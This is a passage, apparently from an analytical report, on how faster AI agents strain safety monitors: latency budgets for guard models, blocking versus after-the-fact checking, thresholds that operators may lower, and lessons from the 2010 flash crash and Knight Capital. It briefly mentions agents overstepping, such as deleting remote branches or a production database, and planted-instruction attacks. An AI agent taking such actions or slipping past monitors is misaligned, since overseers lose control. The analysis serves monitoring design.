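| 14B, 16-bit | 1.30 s | 17.2% |
| 14B, 8-bit | 0.80 s | 23.1% |
| 14B, 8-bit with a fifth of layers at 4-bit | 0.71 s | 26.5% |
| 14B, 8-bit with two-fifths at 4-bit | 0.62 s | 12.9% |
| 14B, 8-bit with three-fifths at 4-bit | 0.56 s | 0% |
| 7B, 16-bit | 0.62 s | −3.3% |
| 7B, 8-bit | 0.39 s | −12.9% |

Mild compression made the large model more profitable, and heavier compression made it useless. The smaller model lost money, and lost more when it ran faster. The test used one day of data for two stocks, so the exact returns mean little, but the pattern is plausible because speed increases both the gains from good decisions and the losses from bad ones.

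Smaller models do better where the decisions are simple. In the fighting game Street Fighter, Kang and colleagues' best player was a 3-billion-parameter model that responded in 195 milliseconds. A model half its size responded in 142 milliseconds but did worse, partly because the game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds gave no advantage. In Pan and colleagues' games, the 27-billion-parameter version of the decision model Clef scored 16.3, while the 9-billion version scored 7.7 despite responding in half the time.

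Cutting an agent's reasoning is the least predictable way to speed it up, and may not speed it up at all. In one case from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, increasing reasoning effort from low to medium raised the score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut the average task time from 492 seconds to 268. An agent that thinks too little at each step presumably needs more steps. Increasing effort from medium to high made tasks take 49% longer and barely improved the score.

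To find out whether a speedup has harmed an agent's judgement, an operator can test the old and new versions on tasks where response time doesn't affect the score. If the new version does worse, it is making worse decisions, even if it scores higher when time counts.

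## Can automated monitors keep pace? Latency budgets for checking agents

People can't review every action a fast agent takes, so operators increasingly use another program to monitor it. Each check can take from a few millionths of a second to several seconds. The slower monitors are usually language models themselves, and when the agent is fast, their checks can take up most of the time in each step.

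A blocking (synchronous) monitor must finish its check before an action can run, so it can prevent harm but makes the agent wait. An after-the-fact (asynchronous) monitor checks actions the agent has already taken, so it doesn't delay the agent but can only limit the damage.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for turning legal and company rules into checks on agents, adds up the delays in a monitored step:

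step time = model + check before the action + tool + check during the action + check after the action

The check before the action is a blocking monitor. The check during the action can cut off a tool call, for instance when the cost passes a limit. The check afterwards can't prevent the action, but the agent has to wait for it before acting again. A monitor that reads a log in the background adds no latency.

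A latency budget is the most time a check may add to a step before operators find it too slow to keep. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the budget Uber set for the guardrail on its customer-facing agents. The guardrail checks each request before the agent receives it and each reply before the customer does, but not the actions in between. Uber's engineers allowed it a fixed fraction of the application's response time, which came to under 100 milliseconds for at least 90% of calls.

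### How long the checks take

Three other papers have timed guard models, which are language models trained to classify what an agent is about to do. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) ran two beside a GPT-5.5 agent that took 3.75 seconds per step on its own. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed its own on AgentDojo, the suite of office, banking and travel tasks mentioned earlier. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on a simulated household robot.

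| Monitor | Delay | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Microseconds to a few milliseconds per check (an estimate) | Ordinary software | Besanson |
| Uber's guardrail | Median 19–25 ms per call, 90th percentile 57–61 ms | One unnamed accelerator, network time excluded | Pal and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.15 s per step | One NVIDIA A40 | Chen and colleagues |
| StepGuard | 0.6 s per check | Not given with the figure | Zheng and colleagues |
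| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s per step | One NVIDIA A40 | Chen and colleagues |
| Robot guards that call one small model | 0.12–0.60 s per episode | Not given with the figure | Wang and colleagues |
| RoboSafe, a robot guard that reasons about every movement | 22.8 s per episode | Not given with the figure | Wang and colleagues |

An episode is a whole household task, so RoboSafe's 22.8 seconds is the total for many checks.

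Much of the difference comes from how many tokens each guard generates. Uber's guardrail generates one token, Llama Guard about 3, Safety Sentry 78 and StepGuard 196. But StepGuard generates 2.5 times as many tokens as Safety Sentry in well under half the time, although both models have 4 billion parameters. The most likely reason is that StepGuard ran on better hardware than Safety Sentry's A40, a fairly old graphics card. If so, an operator could make Safety Sentry much faster without changing the model.

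Uber's guardrail has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It also saves time by writing just one token, and the server can reuse its processing of the 93% of the input that is the same on every call. When the engineers compared candidate models, one with 3 billion parameters was slightly faster than the one they chose (a median of 81 milliseconds against 95, before they improved the serving system). But the smaller model approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests, while the larger one approved at least 99%. The larger model was a little worse at stopping attacks, letting through 15% of those in a general set, compared with 11% for the smaller model.

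The tests also included models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving overhead kept them from reliably meeting the 100-millisecond limit. A company that wants very fast checks may therefore have to run the monitor itself.

### What the extra time gains

Llama Guard answers only "safe" or "unsafe", while Safety Sentry chooses whether to run the action, refuse it or ask the user, and writes a reason and, where necessary, a question. Someone who receives only "unsafe" has to work out the problem from the agent's whole history, so Safety Sentry's extra 1.4 seconds of computing may save that person much more time.

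On its developers' test set, Safety Sentry made the right choice 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it had trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules, while the other models had only a written prompt. On an email service that Safety Sentry hadn't seen in training, its lead was smaller, at 85% to 81%.

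Zheng and colleagues measured Llama Guard's accuracy, which Chen and colleagues did not. On actions drawn from AgentDojo, where the danger usually comes from planted instructions, Llama Guard was right 73% of the time and StepGuard 96%. Llama Guard's score is worse than it looks, because another guard scored 71% without catching a single unsafe action. On openly harmful requests, such as help with fraud, Llama Guard scored 82% and StepGuard 74%. A slower check therefore seems most worthwhile when an action is dangerous only in context, as when an agent sends a harmless-looking file to the wrong person.

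StepGuard also worked well as a live blocking monitor. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%.

In the robot tests, more time mostly produced more caution:

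| Guard | Delay per episode | Attacks that caused harm | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% | – |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 0.00 s | 36% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading only the instruction | Under 0.6 s | 20% | 3% |
| RoboSafe | 22.8 s | 6% | 91% |

RoboSafe intervened on 93% of the attacks and 91% of the safe instructions, so it barely distinguished between them. The robot completed only 11% of its legitimate tasks with RoboSafe running, compared with 65% without a guard. Llama Guard took a small fraction of the time RoboSafe did, prevented more than half of the harm and rarely interfered with legitimate tasks.

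When Wang and colleagues gave Llama Guard the robot's camera image as well as the text, it missed 54% of attacks, up from 40% with text alone. They suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes a dangerous instruction look more innocent.

How soon a check can stop an agent also depends on when the check runs. AgentSpec's rules take almost no time, but they examine individual movements, so by the time a rule blocks one, the robot has already made its plan and carried out part of it. A model that reads the instruction first is slower, but it can stop the task before the robot starts planning.

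### When only the agent gets faster

With Safety Sentry checking every action, the GPT-5.5 agent takes 3.75 + 1.57 = 5.32 seconds per step. Suppose the agent, including its tools, becomes ten times faster:

| Agent | Check | Monitored step | Share spent on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 s | Safety Sentry, 1.57 s | 5.32 s | 30% |
| 0.375 s | Safety Sentry, 1.57 s | 1.95 s | 81% |
| 0.375 s | Safety Sentry ten times faster, 0.157 s | 0.53 s | 30% |
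| 0.375 s | Llama Guard, 0.15 s | 0.53 s | 29% |

If the agent becomes ten times faster but Safety Sentry doesn't get faster, the monitored step becomes only 2.7 times faster. Even an agent that took no time would make the step only 3.4 times faster.

As with holds, a faster agent makes the check more tempting to drop. Removing the check makes the original agent 1.4 times faster and the fast agent 5.2 times faster. StepGuard currently takes only about 7% of the total time for an AgentDojo task, but if everything else ran ten times faster, its share would rise to about 44%.

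An operator could keep the check but run it on only one action in five. This would cut the fast agent's average step to 0.69 seconds but leave the other four unchecked. The operator could instead check every action with Llama Guard, which would make the average step slightly shorter still but lose the written reason and probably a good deal of accuracy.

Uber's way of setting a latency budget also leaves less time for checks as applications get faster. If the allowance is a fixed fraction of the response time, making an application ten times faster cuts a 100-millisecond allowance to 10 milliseconds. Uber's guardrail already takes a median of at least 19 milliseconds.

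Speeding up the monitor as well should work if it writes out its reasoning, because it benefits from faster token generation just as the agent does. A monitor that outputs a single token gains much less, since it spends nearly all its time processing its input. It needs faster input processing or better reuse of earlier computation. Either way, the operator has to pay for fast inference for both the agent and the monitor, and only the spending on the agent makes the product visibly better.

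If the agent and the check both become ten times faster, the check still takes 30% of each step, but any questions for people arrive ten times as often. In its developers' tests, Safety Sentry needlessly turned about 5% of harmless actions into questions. That would mean one needless question about every 105 seconds at 5.32 seconds per step, and one every 10 or 11 seconds at 0.53 seconds per step. If each question took a person 30 seconds to answer and the agent carried on with other work while waiting, the number of full-time reviewers needed would rise from about 0.3 to 2.8.

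Safety Sentry has a setting that reduces the number of questions. It assigns a probability to each of its three choices and refuses the action if refusal is the likeliest. Otherwise, it runs the action when

P(run) ÷ (P(run) + P(ask)) ≥ τ

and asks the user when the ratio is lower. The operator chooses the threshold τ. Lowering it produces fewer questions but lets through more actions that deserved one. The best balance in the tests was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a customer-support system. An operator swamped with questions could simply lower τ, and a dashboard that showed only the monitor's speed and coverage would look exactly the same.

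### A one-token filter and a slower second look

Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent avoids much of this trade-off by reasoning about only a few actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes three levels of scrutiny. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. Edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse later, also run unchecked. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

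The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, works in two stages. First, it outputs a single token, "block" or "allow", under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the same model gets almost the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Because so little of the input changes, the server can reuse most of the work of reading it.

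| | After the one-token filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes further than the user wanted, such as deleting remote branches of a code project when the user only asked for a tidy-up.

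Misses can't fall in the second stage, because it examines only what the filter has flagged. It can release an action but can't catch one that has already gone through. From the table, it correctly releases about 95% of the false alarms and wrongly releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter caught. (With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.)

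More reasoning made the classifier less obstructive and somewhat less safe. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

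A user who wanted maximum safety could run the filter alone, but it would interrupt much more often. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops and alerts the user. At the 21 steps a minute from the earlier example, an agent that took only harmless actions would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 checked actions (11 minutes) with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 (4 hours) with both stages.

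Anthropic doesn't give the delay in seconds, but figures from the other guards show why the design suits fast agents. Suppose the filter takes 0.15 seconds, like Llama Guard, and the reasoning takes 1.57 seconds, like Safety Sentry. If 8.5% of actions need the second stage, the average delay is

0.15 + 0.085 × 1.57 = 0.28 seconds

The fast agent's step would then average 0.66 seconds instead of 1.95, with every action still checked at least once.

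The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions, and Anthropic warns against using auto mode to replace careful human review of critical systems. But careful review is rare, and in the later experiment described above, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

### Checking after the fact

A monitor that checks actions after they happen doesn't slow the agent, so the operator has less reason to scale it back. But the agent keeps acting until the result arrives, as it would under a slow human supervisor.

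Safety Sentry could run this way. At 3.75 seconds per step, its 1.57-second check would usually finish before the agent's next action, so at most one bad action would get through before the system stopped the agent. At 0.375 seconds per step, the agent would take about four more actions before the check finished, and one copy of the monitor would fall behind. Five copies would keep up, but the agent would still take those four extra actions because each check would still take 1.57 seconds.

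OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use is much slower. In March 2026, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a shorter delay since. In 30 minutes, an agent that acts every 10 seconds takes 180 actions, and one that acts every second takes 1,800.

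When a monitor reviews a task only after it ends, any actions the agent takes during the review are part of its later work. If a two-hour coding session goes wrong in the first minute, the monitor may not report it until nearly two and a half hours later. Running the agent ten times faster would shorten the session to 12 minutes and bring the report forward to about 42 minutes after the start. At either speed, the agent would finish the whole task before anyone knew about the problem. Speed makes this kind of monitoring worse mainly when the agent goes straight on to more work, or when other systems quickly build on what it did.

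If an agent speeds up, its monitor has to speed up by the same factor to keep the damage constant. An operator who can tolerate ten further actions needs a result within 100 seconds if the agent acts every 10 seconds, and within 10 seconds if it acts every second. These limits include the time it takes to stop the agent, so ten seconds is too short if a person has to read the alert first.

Slow monitoring is still useful for finding patterns of bad behaviour, which developers can then fix. IT Brief Australia reported that over five months the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others they hadn't. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can investigate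 properly. OpenAI eventually wants the monitor to check actions before they run, which would make it a blocking monitor with a far tighter latency budget.

### Should a language model do the checking?

Besanson argues that a blocking check should take no longer than a tool call, and calls a check that needs another language model call "structurally suspect" because it doubles the time for each step and adds the same unpredictability it is meant to control. Besanson prefers fixed rules about things a program can read directly, such as the tool's name, the amount of money or the recipient's identity. For decisions that require understanding language, Besanson recommends training a classifier in advance that always gives the same answer to the same input.

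*SARC* includes a worked example for a purchasing agent. If the agent calls the "create purchase order" tool for €50,000 or more, the system holds the order until a manager approves it, and rejects it if nobody answers within 10 minutes. Checking a rule like this takes almost no time and always produces the same result. In 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task, when the rules tested for exactly the right thing, the agent never broke a strict rule. When Besanson made the tests or their enforcement unreliable, violations returned in proportion to the errors.

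The measured delays only partly support the claim about time. A check would double the length of a step if it used the same large model as the agent and wrote as much, but guards are usually smaller and write less. Safety Sentry adds 42% to the agent's step time. StepGuard's 0.6 seconds is within the range Besanson gives for tool calls, and Uber's guardrail is far below it, so some language models meet the standard Besanson sets for rules. But Besanson assumes that the agent's model takes tens of seconds per step. When an agent takes only 0.375 seconds, Safety Sentry makes each step five times as long, so the claim becomes more accurate as agents speed up.

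Unpredictability is a bigger problem for some guards than for others. Zheng and colleagues found one that changed its verdict on nearly 9% of unsafe actions. When they ran StepGuard three times, with a setting that always picks the most likely next token, its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point. At that setting, a guard model is close to the repeatable classifier that Besanson recommends. But a repeatable guard can still be wrong, just as a badly written rule makes the same mistake every time.

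The strongest evidence against relying on rules alone comes from the robot tests, in which AgentSpec's rules added negligible delay but still let 36% of attacks cause harm. Better rules would presumably have stopped more of them, but someone has to foresee each danger and describe it in terms a program can test. It is very hard to write a rule that checks whether the user has agreed to an action. Anthropic's reasoning stage can at least assess this, though it often gets it wrong.

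Rules and models can work in sequence. In Anthropic's system, fixed lists clear the harmless actions and a classifier handles the rest. Rules can also block actions. A rule that stopped any command to delete a production database until a person confirmed it would have caught the PocketOS deletion in far less than a millisecond, however fast the agent ran. Deciding whether an agent should be searching unrelated files for a password requires a model, so an operator who wants that check on a fast agent will need a fast model.

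## What trading crashes show about fast automated systems

Most of the checks described so far monitor one agent at a time. Large numbers of fast automated programs have traded with each other in financial markets for about two decades, and regulators investigate when something goes badly wrong. Most of these programs are much simpler than an AI agent, but they also act faster than the people responsible for them can follow.

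Two well-documented trading failures had different causes. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, although no program had malfunctioned. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at one firm, Knight Capital, sent out millions of unintended orders.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes much of the report's account and adds its own analysis of the exchange's trading records.

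High-frequency traders, who play a large part in the story, are firms whose programs buy and sell very often but rarely hold much for long. According to the regulators, events unfolded as follows, in Eastern time:

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owns. Prices are already swinging and buyers are scarce.
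- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts at first, but now sell about 2,000 of them to reduce their own risk.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading, but end up with only about 200 more than they started with. They are mostly reselling the same contracts to each other.
- **2:45:28.** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's system automatically pauses trading.
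- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes after five seconds. The price steadies and soon begins to rise.
- **3:08.** The E-mini is almost back where it was before the crash.

The contract fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it.

The fund's program aimed to follow a simple rule:

contracts sold per minute = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule ignored the price and how long the sale should take. It equated heavy trading with plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders reselling contracts to each other also counted as trading, so their resales made the program sell faster without adding any buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.

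On the three previous days, an average of about 99 contracts traded per second. At that volume, the rule would have spread the sale over about 2 hours 20 minutes. Instead, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, a pace that would have finished the whole sale in half an hour.

CME rejected the emphasis on this one seller. In its reply, quoted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange called the sale a legitimate hedge. The sale made up 1.3% of the day's trading and less than 9% of trading while it was under way. But the program's rule kept its share near 9% regardless of the harm it was doing, and much of the other 91% was contracts being resold. The sale is better compared with the number of contracts professional intermediaries were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and slower market makers (traders who stand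 ready to both buy and sell) never held more than 6,000 contracts between them.

### Five seconds without trading

When the pause began, so few buy orders remained that the fund's program, at its average pace, would have used them up in about 24 seconds. During the pause, traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then found a new starting price by auction, as it did at the start of each trading day. The pause and auction gave buyers a chance to respond to the low price before another sale pushed it lower.

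The pause probably helped. According to the regulators, the program kept selling until about 2:51, so the price recovered while the original selling pressure continued. But this is one event with no comparison case, and buyers might have returned without the pause once the price looked low enough.

The pause also didn't protect individual shares, which traded on other exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. Some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but an agent's operator usually can't cancel a bad purchase on the open web.

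### Did the fast traders cause the crash?

In a 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but did make it worse. These traders' programs are good at detecting when the orders at the current best price are about to run out. They take the last few, and the price moves to the next level, where they can trade at a profit.

In trading records from the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of purchases that accepted the best available offer. They accounted for 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose, but 15% of the first 100 bought at the new price. Taking the last orders at a price brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds in a calm market, but in a falling market it removes the last buy orders at each level when few are left below.

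Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues are more cautious about causes in the journal version, *The Flash Crash* (2017). Their main finding is that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices didn't significantly change as the market fell. But the slower market makers did change their behaviour, as theory predicts they will when they reach the limit of the risk they can bear.

The fast traders' programs seem to have behaved much the same on 6 May as on the days before, when nothing went wrong. Testing any one of them in an ordinary market would probably have found no problem, which should worry anyone who tests AI agents one at a time.

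### The trader who faked demand

Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader from west London, with spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them. A large sell order that never trades can still lower the price, because other traders see it and expect a fall. Sarao's program kept several such orders a few price steps from the market price and moved them whenever it came close. On the day of the crash, the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

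The fake orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the E-mini's books. Sarao admitted that they contributed to the extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers that day. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing and admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme over several years, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he later received a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

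Sarao can't have been the whole cause. He manipulated the market on at least 11 other days without setting off a similar crash, and on 6 May he cancelled the orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. But the orders may already have driven buyers away by then.

Sarao's case supports Raghavan and Schneier's argument that speed doesn't help an AI agent when an attacker supplies its observations. Programs that reacted quickly to Sarao's orders were reacting to false information. His own program also had to be fast, because a slower one would have left the fake orders in place long enough for someone to trade against them.

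### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg split a customer's order into many smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once the full order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

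In July 2012, Knight installed new code in place of Power Peg on its eight order-sending servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and Knight didn't require anyone to check the work.

Trading opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders and made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting rid of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

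From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Running the trading system more slowly wouldn't have made staff more likely to read these warnings.

Once trading began, though, speed mattered a great deal, because each further order added to Knight's losses, whereas a single command caused all the damage at PocketOS. If those losses had grown in proportion to its trades, Knight would have lost about $10 million a minute. A system running at a tenth of the speed would have lost about $46 million in the same 45 minutes, and probably less, because smaller positions move prices less.

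Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened but couldn't quickly find its source. Their monitoring screen depended on people to spot problems, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair this one while it was still trading. At one point, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which switched on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse.

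The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached an automatic limit in about a second. A program that compared the number of shares leaving the system with the number customers had ordered would also have caught the fault.

Checks like these would have done little in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, because traders meant to place nearly every order. Even Sarao's fake orders would have passed a check on size or price. The harm came from how the trading programs affected each other. An AI company can look for faults like Knight's by testing its own agent thoroughly, but finding a failure like the flash crash requires testing or watching many companies' agents together.

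### What speed has done for investors

Despite these failures, automated trading has made markets cheaper to use. The usual measure of this cost is the spread, the gap between the lowest price at which someone will sell a share and the highest price at which someone will buy it. An investor who buys a share at $10.02 and immediately sells it at $10.00 loses two cents to the spread.

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automated price updates in 2003. As algorithmic trading increased, spreads narrowed, especially for large companies. A market maker whose program can quickly withdraw an outdated offer takes less risk, so it can offer better prices. The TOCTOU argument for faster agents is similar, because conditions have less time to change between an agent's check and its action.

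Fast traders may also help prices reflect new information sooner. Kirilenko and colleagues found that when high-frequency traders bought the E-mini, its price rose over the next second by 17% of the smallest possible price step, and most of that rise remained 20 seconds later. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that such traders tended to buy before lasting price rises and trade against temporary pricing errors. But someone saving for retirement gains little when prices become accurate a few seconds sooner.

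Most of the fall in trading costs came in the late 1990s and early to mid-2000s, according to the evidence reviewed in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Computers were replacing human dealers then, and firms had not yet begun competing over millionths of a second. The benefits of automation are therefore poor evidence that making automated systems ever faster also helps.

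### A race decided in millionths of a second

Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share for £10.00, and then news makes it worth £10.01. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. Everyone has the same information, so whoever is fastest wins.

Ordinary market data don't show these races, because they leave out the orders that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to trade and cancel. They found that:

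- Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
- The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).
- Races accounted for about 22% of trading in these shares.
- Six firms won 82% of the races.
- A race was worth only about £2 on average, and about a fifth lost money for the winner.

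These small amounts add up because market makers charge everyone slightly more to cover the losses. The researchers estimated the cost at 0.53 hundredths of a percent of the value of trading outside races, compared with just over 3 hundredths for the average spread. Ending the races would therefore reduce the cost of trading by about 17%. About $5 billion a year is at stake if the estimates are applied to stock markets worldwide, but that figure is less certain because it extrapolates from one exchange.

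The race for speed among trading firms is wasteful because only relative speed matters. If every firm becomes ten times faster, the same firms can still win, but all of them will have paid for new equipment. AI agents that compete for concert tickets or underpriced goods could end up in the same position.

In 2015, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then match them all at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time. With an interval of a tenth of a second, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster benefits only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, firms have to compete by offering a better price.

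Budish co-wrote both the proposal and the study that estimated its benefits, and the 17% estimate depends on a model of how market makers would respond. The proposal is also meant to stop races between traders rather than crashes. An auction every tenth of a second might have stopped high-frequency traders from taking the last buy orders in the 2010 crash, but it wouldn't have brought in new buyers.

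A speed bump is a smaller change, in which an exchange briefly delays incoming orders. The US exchange IEX delays them by 350 microseconds so that it can update the prices of certain orders before a faster trader takes advantage of them. If a speed bump delays everyone's orders and cancellations equally, the fastest firm still wins. Unlike the holds discussed earlier, a delay of 350 microseconds is too short for a human supervisor to intervene.

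### Which safeguards would have worked

The two failures can serve as a rough test of the main remedies:

| Safeguard | Flash crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by the firm before each order | Little effect, unless the fund had set a price limit | Could have stopped the orders within seconds |
| Price bands for each share | Would have blocked the most extreme share prices | Would have paused only the shares that moved most |
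| Short pause by the exchange | Came just before the recovery | The faulty orders would have resumed afterwards |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Didn't trip under the rules of the time | Unlikely to trip, since some prices rose and others fell |
| Speed bump | Probably none | None |
| Frequent batch auctions | Uncertain | Little or none |

Checks before each order are the best protection against a faulty program, but only if a firm puts them in the right place. An SEC rule already required US brokers to have such checks when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate meant to confirm this. Knight checked orders before they reached the faulty system, but it had hardly any checks on the orders that system sent out. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case brought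 under the rule. An AI company could make the same mistake by checking a user's request but not the commands its agent then sends.

The market-wide circuit breakers for US stock index futures now trip at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. Trading stops for ten minutes at 7% and 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% breaker would probably have tripped on 6 May 2010, but only near the bottom of the fall.

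Shorter pauses can start sooner. Outside US trading hours, trading in S&P 500 futures stops for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Another mechanism can stop trading for a few seconds, much like the pause in 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues preferred short pauses to taxes or limits on fast trading because they expected fast traders to pass the costs of those measures on to slower traders.

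A halt can also frighten people into selling. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. The early closes probably happened partly because investors rushed to sell before the 7% threshold shut them in. AI agents that know the thresholds could learn to do the same, but faster.

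### When halts got in each other's way

After the flash crash, US exchanges adopted price bands for individual shares. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. This works well when one share has a problem. But on 24 August 2015, the whole market opened sharply lower, and the SEC's staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three each.

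Most of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many shares had opened late or stopped trading, so dealers couldn't tell what the baskets were worth or sell the shares inside them. Some dealers stopped buying, and certain funds fell much further than the shares they held.

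The halts may therefore have worsened the pricing they were meant to protect, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the heavy selling at the opening. Exchanges later changed the rules so that trading in a halted share resumes with an auction at its main exchange before restarting elsewhere.

CME's few-second pause avoids part of the problem by stopping related products together. When the main contract in a group such as stock indexes or metals triggers the pause, the whole group and the related options stop, according to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*. Operators of AI agents could face the same difficulty as the dealers did in 2015. If a safety rule stops the agent that checks inventory while the agent that sells goods keeps running, the halt itself could cause errors.

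### AI agents as traders

So far, few financial firms let AI agents trade on their own. In a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms used AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms self-reported these figures, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to make trading decisions by itself. St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) reports that human traders think agents are a long way from replacing them, partly because of the risk that one goes rogue.

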